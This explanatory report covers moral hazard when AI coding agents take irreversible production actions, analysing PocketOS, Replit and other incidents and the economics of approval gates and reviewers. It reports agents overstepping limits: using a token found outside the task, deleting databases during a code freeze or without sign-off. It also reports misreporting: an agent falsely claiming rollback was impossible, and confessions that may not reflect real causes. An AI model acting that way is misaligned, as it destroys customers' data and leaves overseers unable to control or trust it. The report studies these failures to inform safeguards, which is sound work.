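# Moral hazard when AI agents take irreversible actions in production without human approval

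## What do production, irreversible action, approval gate and moral hazard mean?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and calling tools. Software companies use agents to write code, fix faults and maintain databases, and some let them work in production, the live system and data that customers depend on. Most of what an agent does there is harmless or easy to correct, but a few commands permanently destroy data, and an agent can issue these as quickly as any other. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted production data without anyone's approval.

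A company can guard against this with an approval gate, a point at which an action cannot run until an authorised person has agreed to it. Approval takes time. A company that leaves out the gate saves that time, while its customers may bear part of the loss if something goes wrong. This creates what economists call moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe the care taken.

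### How an agent acts on a live system

A language model on its own only produces text. Everything else an agent does depends on the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers build this software and describes a loop at its centre. A person gives the agent a task, such as finding out why new customers cannot sign up. The harness passes the task to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model returns a proposed command, perhaps a query that lists the columns of the customer table. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another command based on that result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

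According to Zhou and colleagues, the usual limits are a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout. These stop an agent from running forever or spending too much, but they don't prevent a single short command from emptying a table, since that takes one step and costs almost nothing.

For a command to take effect on another system, the harness must show that system that it has permission. It does so with stored credentials, often an access token, which is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password and that carries a set of permissions. The receiving system checks whether the token is valid and what it allows, but it cannot check whether the command is wise or whether the engineer who created the token expected an AI agent to use it. If an agent can read a file that contains a token with delete permission, then in practice the agent has that permission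 too.

Engineers normally test a change before it reaches customers, first in a development copy of the system, often on their own machines, and then in staging, a shared copy that closely resembles production but that no customer relies on. Losing the production database can stop every customer from working, while losing a staging database may waste only an afternoon. The same commands work in both places, and only the address and credentials determine which database they reach. An agent that mistakes production for staging can therefore run a command in production that would have been sensible in staging.

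### Three grades of action

The harm from a mistaken command depends largely on how hard it is to undo. In a database, a transaction is a group of steps that either all take effect or all fail. *Transactions*, a page from the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a bank moving $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. The transfer takes several updates, and a crash halfway through must not leave Bob with money that never left Alice's account. A commit is the command that ends the transaction and makes its changes permanent, while a rollback ends it and discards them.

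An action inside an open database transaction is easy to reverse. Suppose an agent opens a transaction, deletes every row of the customer table, and counts zero remaining rows. No other user of the database has seen the deletion yet, and the agent or whoever is watching can restore the rows with a rollback.

This protection is easy to lose, though. PostgreSQL treats a lone statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, so the same deletion is permanent at once if it is sent without the command that opens a transaction. Only some programs that connect to the database open transactions automatically, so a person may not be able to tell from the agent's command alone whether it can still be rolled back.

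After the commit, an action can at best be undone with extra work. Recovery now depends on a backup, a copy of the data that the company keeps apart from the original. With PostgreSQL, an operator can restore an old backup and replay the archived log of later changes up to any chosen moment. If an agent commits a mass deletion at 14:05 and somebody notices at 16:00, the operator can rebuild the database as it stood at 14:04. But the rebuilt copy lacks the orders that customers placed after that, so someone has to find them and enter them again, possibly while the service is offline. A soft delete makes recovery much easier because the system marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time before destroying it.

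An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or if undoing them would cost nearly as much as the loss itself. The clearest database example is the command that removes a whole database. PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* (2025) explains that the command deletes the directory containing the data, that it has no undo, and that it cannot run inside a transaction block. Because of this last restriction, nobody can reverse it by rolling back a transaction. If the company has no backup, or kept its backups in storage that the agent deleted along with the database, the data are gone.

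A command's grade depends on whether its effects can be undone in practice, not on its name. Dropping a database is painful but recoverable for a company that archives its backups and logs where the agent cannot reach them. Deleting a few thousand rows is close to irreversible if the company's last backup is six months old, since reconstructing half a year of records by hand may cost the company about as much as losing them. Some harmless-sounding commands also belong in the worst grade. A schema migration is a scripted change to the structure of a database, such as adding a column or splitting a table. Engineers run migrations routinely, but one that removes a column destroys all the data in it.

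Restoring the data does not always undo the effects of changing it. Once a transaction commits, other programs can read its results and act on them. If a program sends a payment because of a wrong balance, correcting the balance does not reverse the payment.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

The easiest precaution is to write "ask before deleting anything" into the prompt, the text the model receives with its task. This probably makes the model more likely to stop and ask, but it doesn't make deletion impossible, because the harness runs whatever command the model proposes, whether or not the model has asked first.

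The instruction can fail in several ways. The model may not recognise a command as a deletion, which is an easy mistake with a migration or anything called a "reset". It may treat the task itself as permission. The instruction may also disappear from the model's input, which has a limited length. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that make room by summarising older parts of a conversation, and nothing guarantees that a summary will keep a rule about deletions.

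An approval gate works outside the model. The harness, database or hosting platform compares each proposed command with a rule and, if the rule applies, holds the command until an authorised person approves it. The gate therefore does not depend on the model following the rule. Zhou and colleagues describe permissions and policies of this kind as constraints that the harness enforces while the agent runs, and that developers would otherwise have to put in prompts. A company can set them at different levels, so a rule for the whole organisation binds a project team even if the team would prefer not to have it.

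Developers place human checks at different points in the agent's loop. Some harnesses pause before every consequential action. Others let the agent work alone and call for a person only when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or access to sensitive data. This works if someone has thought of the right signals. A third design lets the agent act and then shows a person the result. That is reasonable when the work sits in an uncommitted transaction or a draft, but if the agent has dropped a database, the reviewer only learns about the loss sooner. Review after the action is therefore not an approval gate in the sense used here.

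An approval gate covers only the route on which someone installed it. If a company puts a gate on database commands but leaves the agent a token for the hosting platform, the agent may be able to delete the storage underneath the database without approval. Human reviewers may also develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention from being asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. Some companies therefore use a machine reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. For both human and machine reviewers, the catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops.

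Someone chooses how much control humans have over an agent, and that person may not be the one who loses data. This matters most for incentives. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose permission modes range from fully autonomous execution to mandatory approval of every tool call.

### Where the idea of moral hazard comes from

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term "moral hazard" to the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade. An owner with a fully insured warehouse has less reason to prevent a fire, and a dishonest owner may have a reason to start one. Insurers of the time attributed moral hazard to bad character as well as temptation, and one of their remedies was to refuse to insure certain people.

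Economists removed most of the moral judgement from the idea of moral hazard. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why the market did not offer complete insurance against medical costs, and in 1968 Mark Pauly replied that complete insurance might not be desirable. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, quotes his argument that insured people who seek more care act out of "rational economic behavior" and not "moral perfidy". Everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost of each patient's extra care, so the patient pays almost none of it and has little reason to use less. Pauly's comment, reprinted as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), adds that fully insured people use care as though it were free, but the premium has to cover all that use, and at that price they may prefer not to buy the insurance at all. Arrow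 accepted the point in his published answer.

The fire insurers worried about what owners did before a fire, which *The morals of moral hazard* calls ex ante moral hazard. Pauly's patients run up costs after they fall ill, which the paper calls ex post moral hazard. Leaving out an approval gate is ex ante moral hazard because it changes the chance that data will be lost.

Moral hazard extends beyond insurance. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers any relationship in which one party acts, another shares in the result, and the second cannot see what the first has done. Its examples are insurance, employment and the delegation of decisions. Economists call the party who acts the agent and the party who relies on the agent the principal. Goldstein, in the corporate finance lecture slides *Moral Hazard*, uses the common term for the problem between them, hidden action.

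In Holmstrom's model, the economist's agent chooses an action *a*, which one can read as effort or care. The outcome, *x* = *x*(*a*, *θ*), depends on that action and on luck, *θ*. The principal sees *x* but neither *a* nor *θ*, so a contract can base the agent's share, *s*(*x*), only on the outcome. The agent then picks the *a* that maximises the expected value of *U*(*s*(*x*)) − *V*(*a*), where *U* is the benefit of the payment and *V* the burden of the effort. Extra care benefits the agent only through its effect on *s*(*x*), so an agent whose share hardly changes when things go badly has little reason to take it.

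One of his examples is a repairer whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With the numbers Holmstrom picks, an owner who can observe the effort pays a flat fee of ¼ and requires an effort of 1. An owner who sees only the running time has to tie the pay to it, and even under the best such contract the effort falls to ½, which halves the machine's average running time. The effort falls because the repairer dislikes risk, not because he is lazy or dishonest by any ordinary standard. A contract that made him bear the full consequences of every breakdown would expose him to too much bad luck.

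Moral hazard requires both a conflict of interests and actions that others cannot perfectly observe, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart. Full insurance would do no harm if people were equally careful no matter who paid for the losses. An insurer that could see every careless act could cover true accidents and refuse to pay for recklessness. Leaving part of the loss with the party who takes the risk reduces the conflict of interests, and Holmström shows that the best accident insurance includes a deductible for this reason. Monitoring makes actions easier to observe, and in his model any additional information about the action, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off.

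### Whose moral hazard it is

The word "agent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In economics, an agent is a party with its own interests, who gains by saving effort and loses when a contract imposes a penalty. An AI agent that deletes a database pays no damages and loses no customers or wages, so no one can shift any of the loss onto it or away from it. Its errors are a reliability problem, and the moral hazard lies with the people and firms who delegate to it.

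The main party subject to moral hazard is the deployer, the company or person who gives an AI agent access to a live system. The deployer acts as a principal when it gives the software a task, but it is an agent in the economist's sense to its customers, who have entrusted it with their data and depend on how much care it takes. A loss would harm these customers, though they had no say in how the deployer set up the AI agent. They can't normally see whether an approval gate exists or whether someone switched it off to meet a deadline. They also learn little from the outcome, because if accidents are rare, a careless deployer with average luck would go a year without one, just as a careful deployer would.

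The same pattern can appear inside the deployer, where an engineer who turns off approval requests gets credit for fast work while the employer carries the risk. It can also appear with the vendor, a company that supplies the model, the agent software or the hosting platform. A vendor chooses its product's default settings, and if its contract limits what it owes after a deletion, it can gain from speed without bearing all of the risk.

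None of this proves that the effect is large. Baker argues that conventional economic accounts exaggerate how much real insurance changes people's behaviour, and the same caution applies to AI agents. A deployer that destroys its customers' records is likely to lose some of those customers and to worry about the damage, so it has reasons to be careful even if no contract requires it. The strength of those reasons depends on how much of the loss the deployer bears. This leaves two questions: when should an AI agent have to wait for a person's approval, and who should bear the loss when it acts without waiting?

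## What happened when agents destroyed production data without sign-off?

The best-documented case comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway, its hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day, and Railway published its own account on 28 April. The two accounts agree about the request but differ on how much PocketOS could have done to prevent the deletion. The first reports of what PocketOS had lost were at best premature.

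### How PocketOS lost its database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

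Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line, but it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control an account. The agent sent the API a single "volumeDelete" instruction for a volume that held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes them. The newest copy that PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

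Railway confirms the central steps in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the company's API accepted the request just as it would have accepted one from an ordinary deployment script. Railway's website delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, during which anyone with access could cancel them, but the older API route that the agent used had no delay.

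Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

### What PocketOS got back

When Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with what he called "significant data gaps". All reservations and new customer records from the past three months were missing. He was rebuilding what he could from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

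The data was then recovered, but reports differ on when Crane announced it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, dates the announcement to Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces it with the date 27 April, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, also reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on Monday. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post written late on Sunday in America would carry Monday's date in Europe.

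On Wednesday 29 April Cooper told ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane gave the same figure. The half hour excludes the time between the agent deleting the volume and the two men speaking, so it is consistent with an outage of more than a day. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole wait was two days, during which PocketOS ran on the old backup. Most of the delay was therefore spent reaching someone at Railway who could find the data and was prepared to act.

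So Crane's three-month gap refers to the data as it stood on Saturday, and Railway's claim that the customer was "back up with all their data" refers to the following week. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* still says PocketOS could not recover its recent data in full, which matches Crane's first post but contradicts both parties' later statements. Tom's Hardware more carefully calls the restoration "apparently" complete. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked. None of these accounts addresses the new bookings that customers had presumably been entering into the old copy for two days, which someone would have had to merge with the recovered records.

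It isn't clear which copy PocketOS's data was recovered from. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He also says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable", which suggests they may have survived too. PocketOS could not retrieve the surviving copy on its own. On Friday afternoon, neither Crane nor anyone watching the agent had reason to expect a recovery, so the recovery doesn't show that the command was safe to run without approval.

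### Who could have stopped it, and who paid

PocketOS could have taken several simple precautions, such as keeping the token where the agent could not read it and keeping a recent copy of the database outside Railway. The second took no special skill. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, another customer mentions adding an extra backup template to a project after reading Crane's post.

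When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site. That is a weak defence, since an agent that can read a token can use it. Crane's better defence is that he did not know what the token could do. He says that Railway's process for creating it gave no warning, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything.

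Abdelwahab disputes part of this. Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or a single environment such as staging, but PocketOS had used one that covered the whole account. He concedes, though, that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required. On this evidence, a customer could have avoided the problem, but only by taking more care than a typical customer probably would.

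Railway could also have prevented the loss on its own. It already delayed deletions made through its website, and it extended the delay to its API within days of the incident. Because Railway added this precaution so quickly, it was probably inexpensive. Cooper told ABC News that such improvements were already in development, so Railway may just have been late in releasing them.

Cursor's part is harder to judge. Anysphere's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production, and its published advice recommends human approval for privileged operations. PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project settings, as text for the model to read. Crane does not say whether the agent was set to ask before running commands. If PocketOS had switched such requests off to save time, this would be a clear case of a deployer skipping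 human approval. If the requests were on and Cursor ran the command anyway, the product would be at fault. Anysphere could probably settle the matter, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from it or from Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and ABC News was still seeking comment from both.

Crane believes "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway made the loss inevitable. Many readers found this one-sided. On the discussion site Hacker News, one commenter said they had read to the end looking for the part where the author took some responsibility. Others thought Railway was partly to blame for issuing such powerful tokens without a clear warning. Crane argued in the thread that all destructive actions should require human intervention.

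The immediate harm fell mostly on people who had made none of these choices. The rental businesses did emergency work by hand on a Saturday while renters waited at counters. Some of the newer businesses no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out, although the recovery may have shortened it. He spent at least a full day helping customers reconstruct their bookings, consulted lawyers, and had to explain himself to clients, some of whom had been with him for five years. Railway lost staff time and received a good deal of bad publicity. ABC News counted more than 6.8 million views of Crane's post. No account mentions any harm to Anysphere or Anthropic beyond the publicity, and none estimates how much the rental businesses lost.

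This partly fits the pattern of moral hazard, because the rental businesses carried a large part of the loss and could not have known how PocketOS stored its tokens. But Crane also suffered the consequences, and nothing he has said suggests that he weighed the risk and decided his customers could bear it. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Someone who wrongly believes he is safe will take too little care even if the entire loss would be his own. An economist would reply that checking whether you are protected is itself a form of care, and that Railway's documentation included the warning about backups. Crane's complaint that the warning was "buried" is a fair criticism of Railway, but it also suggests that PocketOS had not looked very hard.

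### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin had tried something closer to an approval rule, and it also failed. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, which hosts software that its agent writes from users' plain-language descriptions. His almost daily posts about the experiment on X and the public replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, are the main record of what happened.

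After about a week, Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He repeatedly told the agent, sometimes in capitals, not to change anything without his explicit permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that changed the database's schema and wiped the live data, including records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit did not yet separate development and production databases by default, so the command reached the data Lemkin was relying on.

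When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent answered that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database in this case. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported that it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks reassembling records that he could restore in minutes.

He had few ways to prevent the deletion while still using the service. He had already written instructions, and he complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. In effect, he wanted an approval gate that the product didn't have. He could have kept his own copy of the data, or stopped trusting the agent with anything valuable when he caught it filling the application with invented records before the deletion. Replit was much better placed to prevent the loss, because it ran the agent, the database and the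 hosting.

Masad accepted this, writing that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had worked through the weekend on automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and talk without touching the code, offered Lemkin a refund and announced a review of the incident. The deletion alarmed Lemkin and took up his time. It also embarrassed Replit, which had to spend money and engineering time on its response. Few outsiders depended on the application because it was still an experiment.

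Lemkin's case differs from PocketOS in who could be held accountable. Lemkin had one supplier, which could not plausibly blame anyone else. Crane was using an Anthropic model inside a tool from Anysphere, and it acted on storage at Railway with a token he had created himself. Anthropic, Anysphere, Railway and Crane could each name another of the four whose precaution would have prevented the loss.

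### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both incidents became famous largely because of what the agents wrote afterwards. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results from the database. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing", and many news reports treated it the same way.

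When a language model is asked why it did something, it produces a likely continuation of the text in front of it, as it does with any other question. That text includes the rules it received, the commands it issued and an upset user's question about the deletion, so an apologetic list of broken rules is a very likely continuation. The model has no separate record of the computation that selected the deletion command, and it would probably write much the same apology whatever the real cause. Futurism cautioned for this reason that Crane's account relies on the AI's diagnosis of itself, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the tone to the obsequiousness of chatbots in general.

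A language model's fluent explanation can leave out what actually changed its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. Those models are now old, and newer ones may explain themselves somewhat better.

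The text has some value because parts of it restate facts from the conversation that someone can check, such as the wording of a rule or the absence of any request to delete. Even these parts need careful reading. The rule that Cursor's agent quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent "confessed" to breaking a rule that, read literally, did not cover what it had done. Replit's agent also gave its user false information about the rollback, when the user badly needed the truth.

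In the PocketOS case, Railway independently confirms the request, the account-wide token, the file on disk and the missing delay. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the project rules and the harm to customers come only from Crane's account, though he has no obvious reason to have invented them. The only evidence that the agent assumed the deletion would affect just staging is the text it generated afterwards. That explanation may well be right, since it fits the agent's behaviour, but a language model would supply a neat explanation even if it were wrong. The agent's output from just before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

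### Four further cases

In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, described how an AI agent had deleted his production database. He had been using Claude Code to manage servers through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what it has built. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform began to build duplicates of existing infrastructure. He supplied the old file while the agent was removing the duplicates. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command on everything the file listed, including the database, which held two and a half years of students' coursework. Its automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after about a day. He now pays roughly a tenth more for hosting because he bought a higher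 level of support to get help quickly. He blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands and said that he would run destructive ones himself from then on.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent had chosen to delete an environment and rebuild it. Amazon disputed that this was an AI incident and publicly blamed "user error". It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only a service for reviewing cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon nevertheless introduced compulsory peer review for access to production.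 Neither account describes a loss of customer data, but the agent apparently destroyed part of a live system without a second person's approval.

A case from July 2026 caused a more lasting loss. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report from a Russian security news site, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment and destroyed a developer's database. Backups saved only part of the data. The article warns against unrestricted permissions, and its title quotes the agent's message to its user: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Opus 5 was considerably stronger than the model PocketOS used, but it appears to have made the same kind of mistake. One case cannot show whether stronger models make it less often.

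Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the fourth case. An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season, which destroyed months of work and left the show unable to air.

"User error" and "the AI went rogue" can describe the same event: somebody granted too broad a permission, and an agent used it in a way nobody wanted. People tend to stress the half that suits their interests. Amazon, which sells Kiro, has reason to blame the permissions. Crane, who had set up his own permissions, stressed the tool and the host. Grigorev is the exception, but he also had the least to gain from blaming anyone else, because he both ran the agent and owned the platform.

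### Why the counts give no rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted 44 incidents involving AI agents by May 2026. Cyera, which sells data-security software, has published a count of 188. Cyera benefits if the problem looks large, which is a reason to check its definitions before repeating its number, though not proof that the number is wrong. The totals might differ because the two organisations covered different dates, used different definitions or searched in different ways.

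The underlying records vary widely in quality. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms attributed to AI. Its entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, lists three news reports, labels its attributions as alleged and notes that Railway helped to recover the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) comes from a monitor that collects news automatically. Its AI-generated summary records "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery, so anyone who adds up losses from such entries will include some that lasted only a weekend.

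Unverified complaints are even less reliable. In May 2026, a Railway customer, danniel-porto, reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database for which he had no backup. An automated reply pointed out that his screenshots showed both changes as "discarded", which would mean they never took effect. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, described a similar deletion in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* and later marked the thread as solved, with no reply and no word on whether the data was recovered. Both databases may have survived, so counting these complaints as two destroyed databases could overstate the losses.

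Any count of these incidents also depends on which ones qualify. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an agent that allegedly wiped a developer's files. Such a deletion is clearly destructive, but the files were not a live system that customers depended on. The Kiro outage did involve a live system, but no data loss was reported.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents destroy production data, because nobody publishes the number of occasions on which an agent had the power to do so. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million such occasions, the rate would be about one in 5,300, but if they came from a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million. A deployer might sensibly require approval at the first rate but not at the second. For the same reason, a rising count of incidents may only mean that more people are using agents.

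The record of incidents is also incomplete and skewed. A company that loses data and quietly restores it has little reason to tell anyone. The public cases come largely from founders with an audience, like Crane and Lemkin, or from firms so big that journalists have sources inside them. Dramatic losses and quotable apologies spread more widely than dull ones. The published cases may overstate or understate the typical damage, because serious losses attract attention but also give companies more reason to hide them.

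Surveys don't measure how often agents destroy production data. ACS cites one by the security company Rubrik in which 86 per cent of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. Those answers reflect worry, and Rubrik sells protection against that risk. ACS also describes a February 2026 preprint in which university researchers gave agents access to file systems and email accounts, and some of the agents took destructive actions. Tests like this can show that these failures happen under known conditions, but the researchers chose the conditions, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

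## When should an agent have to wait for approval?

Nobody knows how often agents propose destructive actions in production, but every deployer has to choose which actions require human approval. That choice depends on the chance *p* that a proposed action is harmful, the loss *L* if a harmful action runs, the reviewer's catch rate *q*, and the cost *c* of one review, including the delay.

Without a gate, the expected loss from each action is *p* · *L*. With one, the reviewer stops a share *q* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* · (1 − *q*) · *L*. But the company pays *c* for every review, including reviews of harmless actions. The gate therefore prevents *p* · *q* · *L* of expected loss per action, and it is worth having when

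*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*.

Here *L* includes losses to customers and other third parties. A deployer that counts only its own share of *L* will find fewer approval gates worthwhile.

In an invented example, one in 2,000 of the database changes that an agent proposes would destroy data, the loss would be $200,000, and a review costs $15. The expected loss without review is $100 per change. A reviewer who stops 90 per cent of harmful changes saves an average of $90 per change, six times the cost of the review. A reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent, the share that human testers stopped in a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), saves only $13.60, less than the review costs. Review breaks even here at a catch rate of 15 per cent.

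Now suppose the company adds a soft delete, and undoing a mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss per action drops from $100 to $1, and even the good reviewer saves only 90 cents of that. The soft delete saves $99 per action, more than the reviewer could.

### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also block some harmless actions. If *f* is the share of harmless actions they block and *b* the cost of each wrongful block, the gate has to save more than *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *b*. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the machine reviewer in Claude Code, cites Anthropic's estimate that 0.4 per cent of harmless actions were wrongly blocked. If each wrongful block wasted $50 of an engineer's time, wrongful blocks would add about 20 cents per action. That is small compared with a $15 human review, but a machine review may cost only a few cents, so wrongful blocks could be its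 main expense.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same dangerous actions. If their errors were unrelated, the second would catch its usual share of whatever the first missed. In Anthropic's study, the company's classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those 116, or about 5 per cent, compared with the 13.6 per cent they stopped overall. Putting the testers behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In the invented example, the extra protection is worth 57 cents per action, but the review costs $15. Errors can overlap because a request that wrongly describes the production database as staging will mislead every reviewer who relies on the description.

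*p* is harder to estimate than the other three values. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), rare, severe failures may take more observations to measure than a deployment can gather. With the good reviewer in the example, the gate is worthwhile unless *p* is below one in 12,000. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is that low, a company would need to see about 36,000 consecutive actions without a harmful one. At twenty database changes a week, this would take nearly 35 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

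A good approval record can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a reviewer may approve every database query only after correcting its target environment. The approval rate is then 100 per cent even though the agent keeps choosing the wrong database. A company that wants to estimate *p* has to record the corrections too.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer must decide now. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should build on wild land whose future value is uncertain. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting keeps both choices open. If the planner expects to learn more, the case for building now is weaker, because building gives up the chance to act on the new information. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it exists even for a planner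 who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

In another invented example, an agent proposes to remove a database column that looks unused, which would save $500 in upkeep. There is a 1 in 500 chance that a forgotten program still needs the column, in which case removing it would lose the company $200,000. Removing the column now is worth $500 − $400 = $100 on average, so a reviewer who can only accept or refuse should accept. But if a week of logs would reveal any program that reads the column, and the wait costs $20, checking the logs first is worth about $479 on average, because the company would remove the column only if nothing uses it. Reviewers should therefore be able to postpone a decision as well as accept or refuse.

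Waiting has this value only if someone uses the time to learn something. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when an intruder is copying data while a request to disconnect the affected machine waits for approval.

### Why gating everything can catch less

Each new gate leaves reviewers with less attention for the others. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The burden of an extra gate is therefore greater than *c*, because it includes the harm that reviewers then miss at other gates.

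Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day. Five carry an expected loss of $100 each, as in the first example, and the other 95 carry an expected loss of 25 cents each. If people review only those five and stop 90 per cent of the harmful ones, they prevent $450 of expected loss a day at a cost of $75. If they review all 100 and their catch rate falls to 30 per cent, they prevent about $157 at a cost of $1,500. The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, but reviewing everything prevents less harm than reviewing only the five once the catch rate drops below 86 per cent, so it would then be the worse choice even if reviews were free.

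Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, respond to this problem by applying fixed rules before asking a person. Software blocks forbidden actions and allows listed low-risk ones, so a human reviews only what remains. A company can also make a few important approvals harder for users who are tired of prompts to turn off. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which an agent must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The system's "autopilot" level removes confirmation altogether, but it is not the default.

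### Competing rules, tried on one migration

People who agree that some actions should wait for approval still disagree about which ones. A hypothetical case makes their rules easier to compare. A company has 100,000 customers and no recent backup. An agent has to move customers' phone numbers into a new table, so it creates the table, copies the numbers, switches the application to the new table and removes the old column. The copying script has a fault and skips 3,000 numbers typed in an unusual format. Those numbers are safe until the agent removes the old column. In a variant, the script works, but the agent is connected to production when the engineer meant it to practise in staging.

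**One proposal is to require confirmation for every destructive operation.** After losing PocketOS's database, Crane called for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. In his post, as quoted by the blog IP Carrier, he suggests typing the name of the storage volume or approving the operation by text message or email. Engineers call approval by text or email "out of band" because it travels through a separate channel from the command. Typing the name is the weakest of his suggestions, since an agent that can send the deletion command can often supply the name too.

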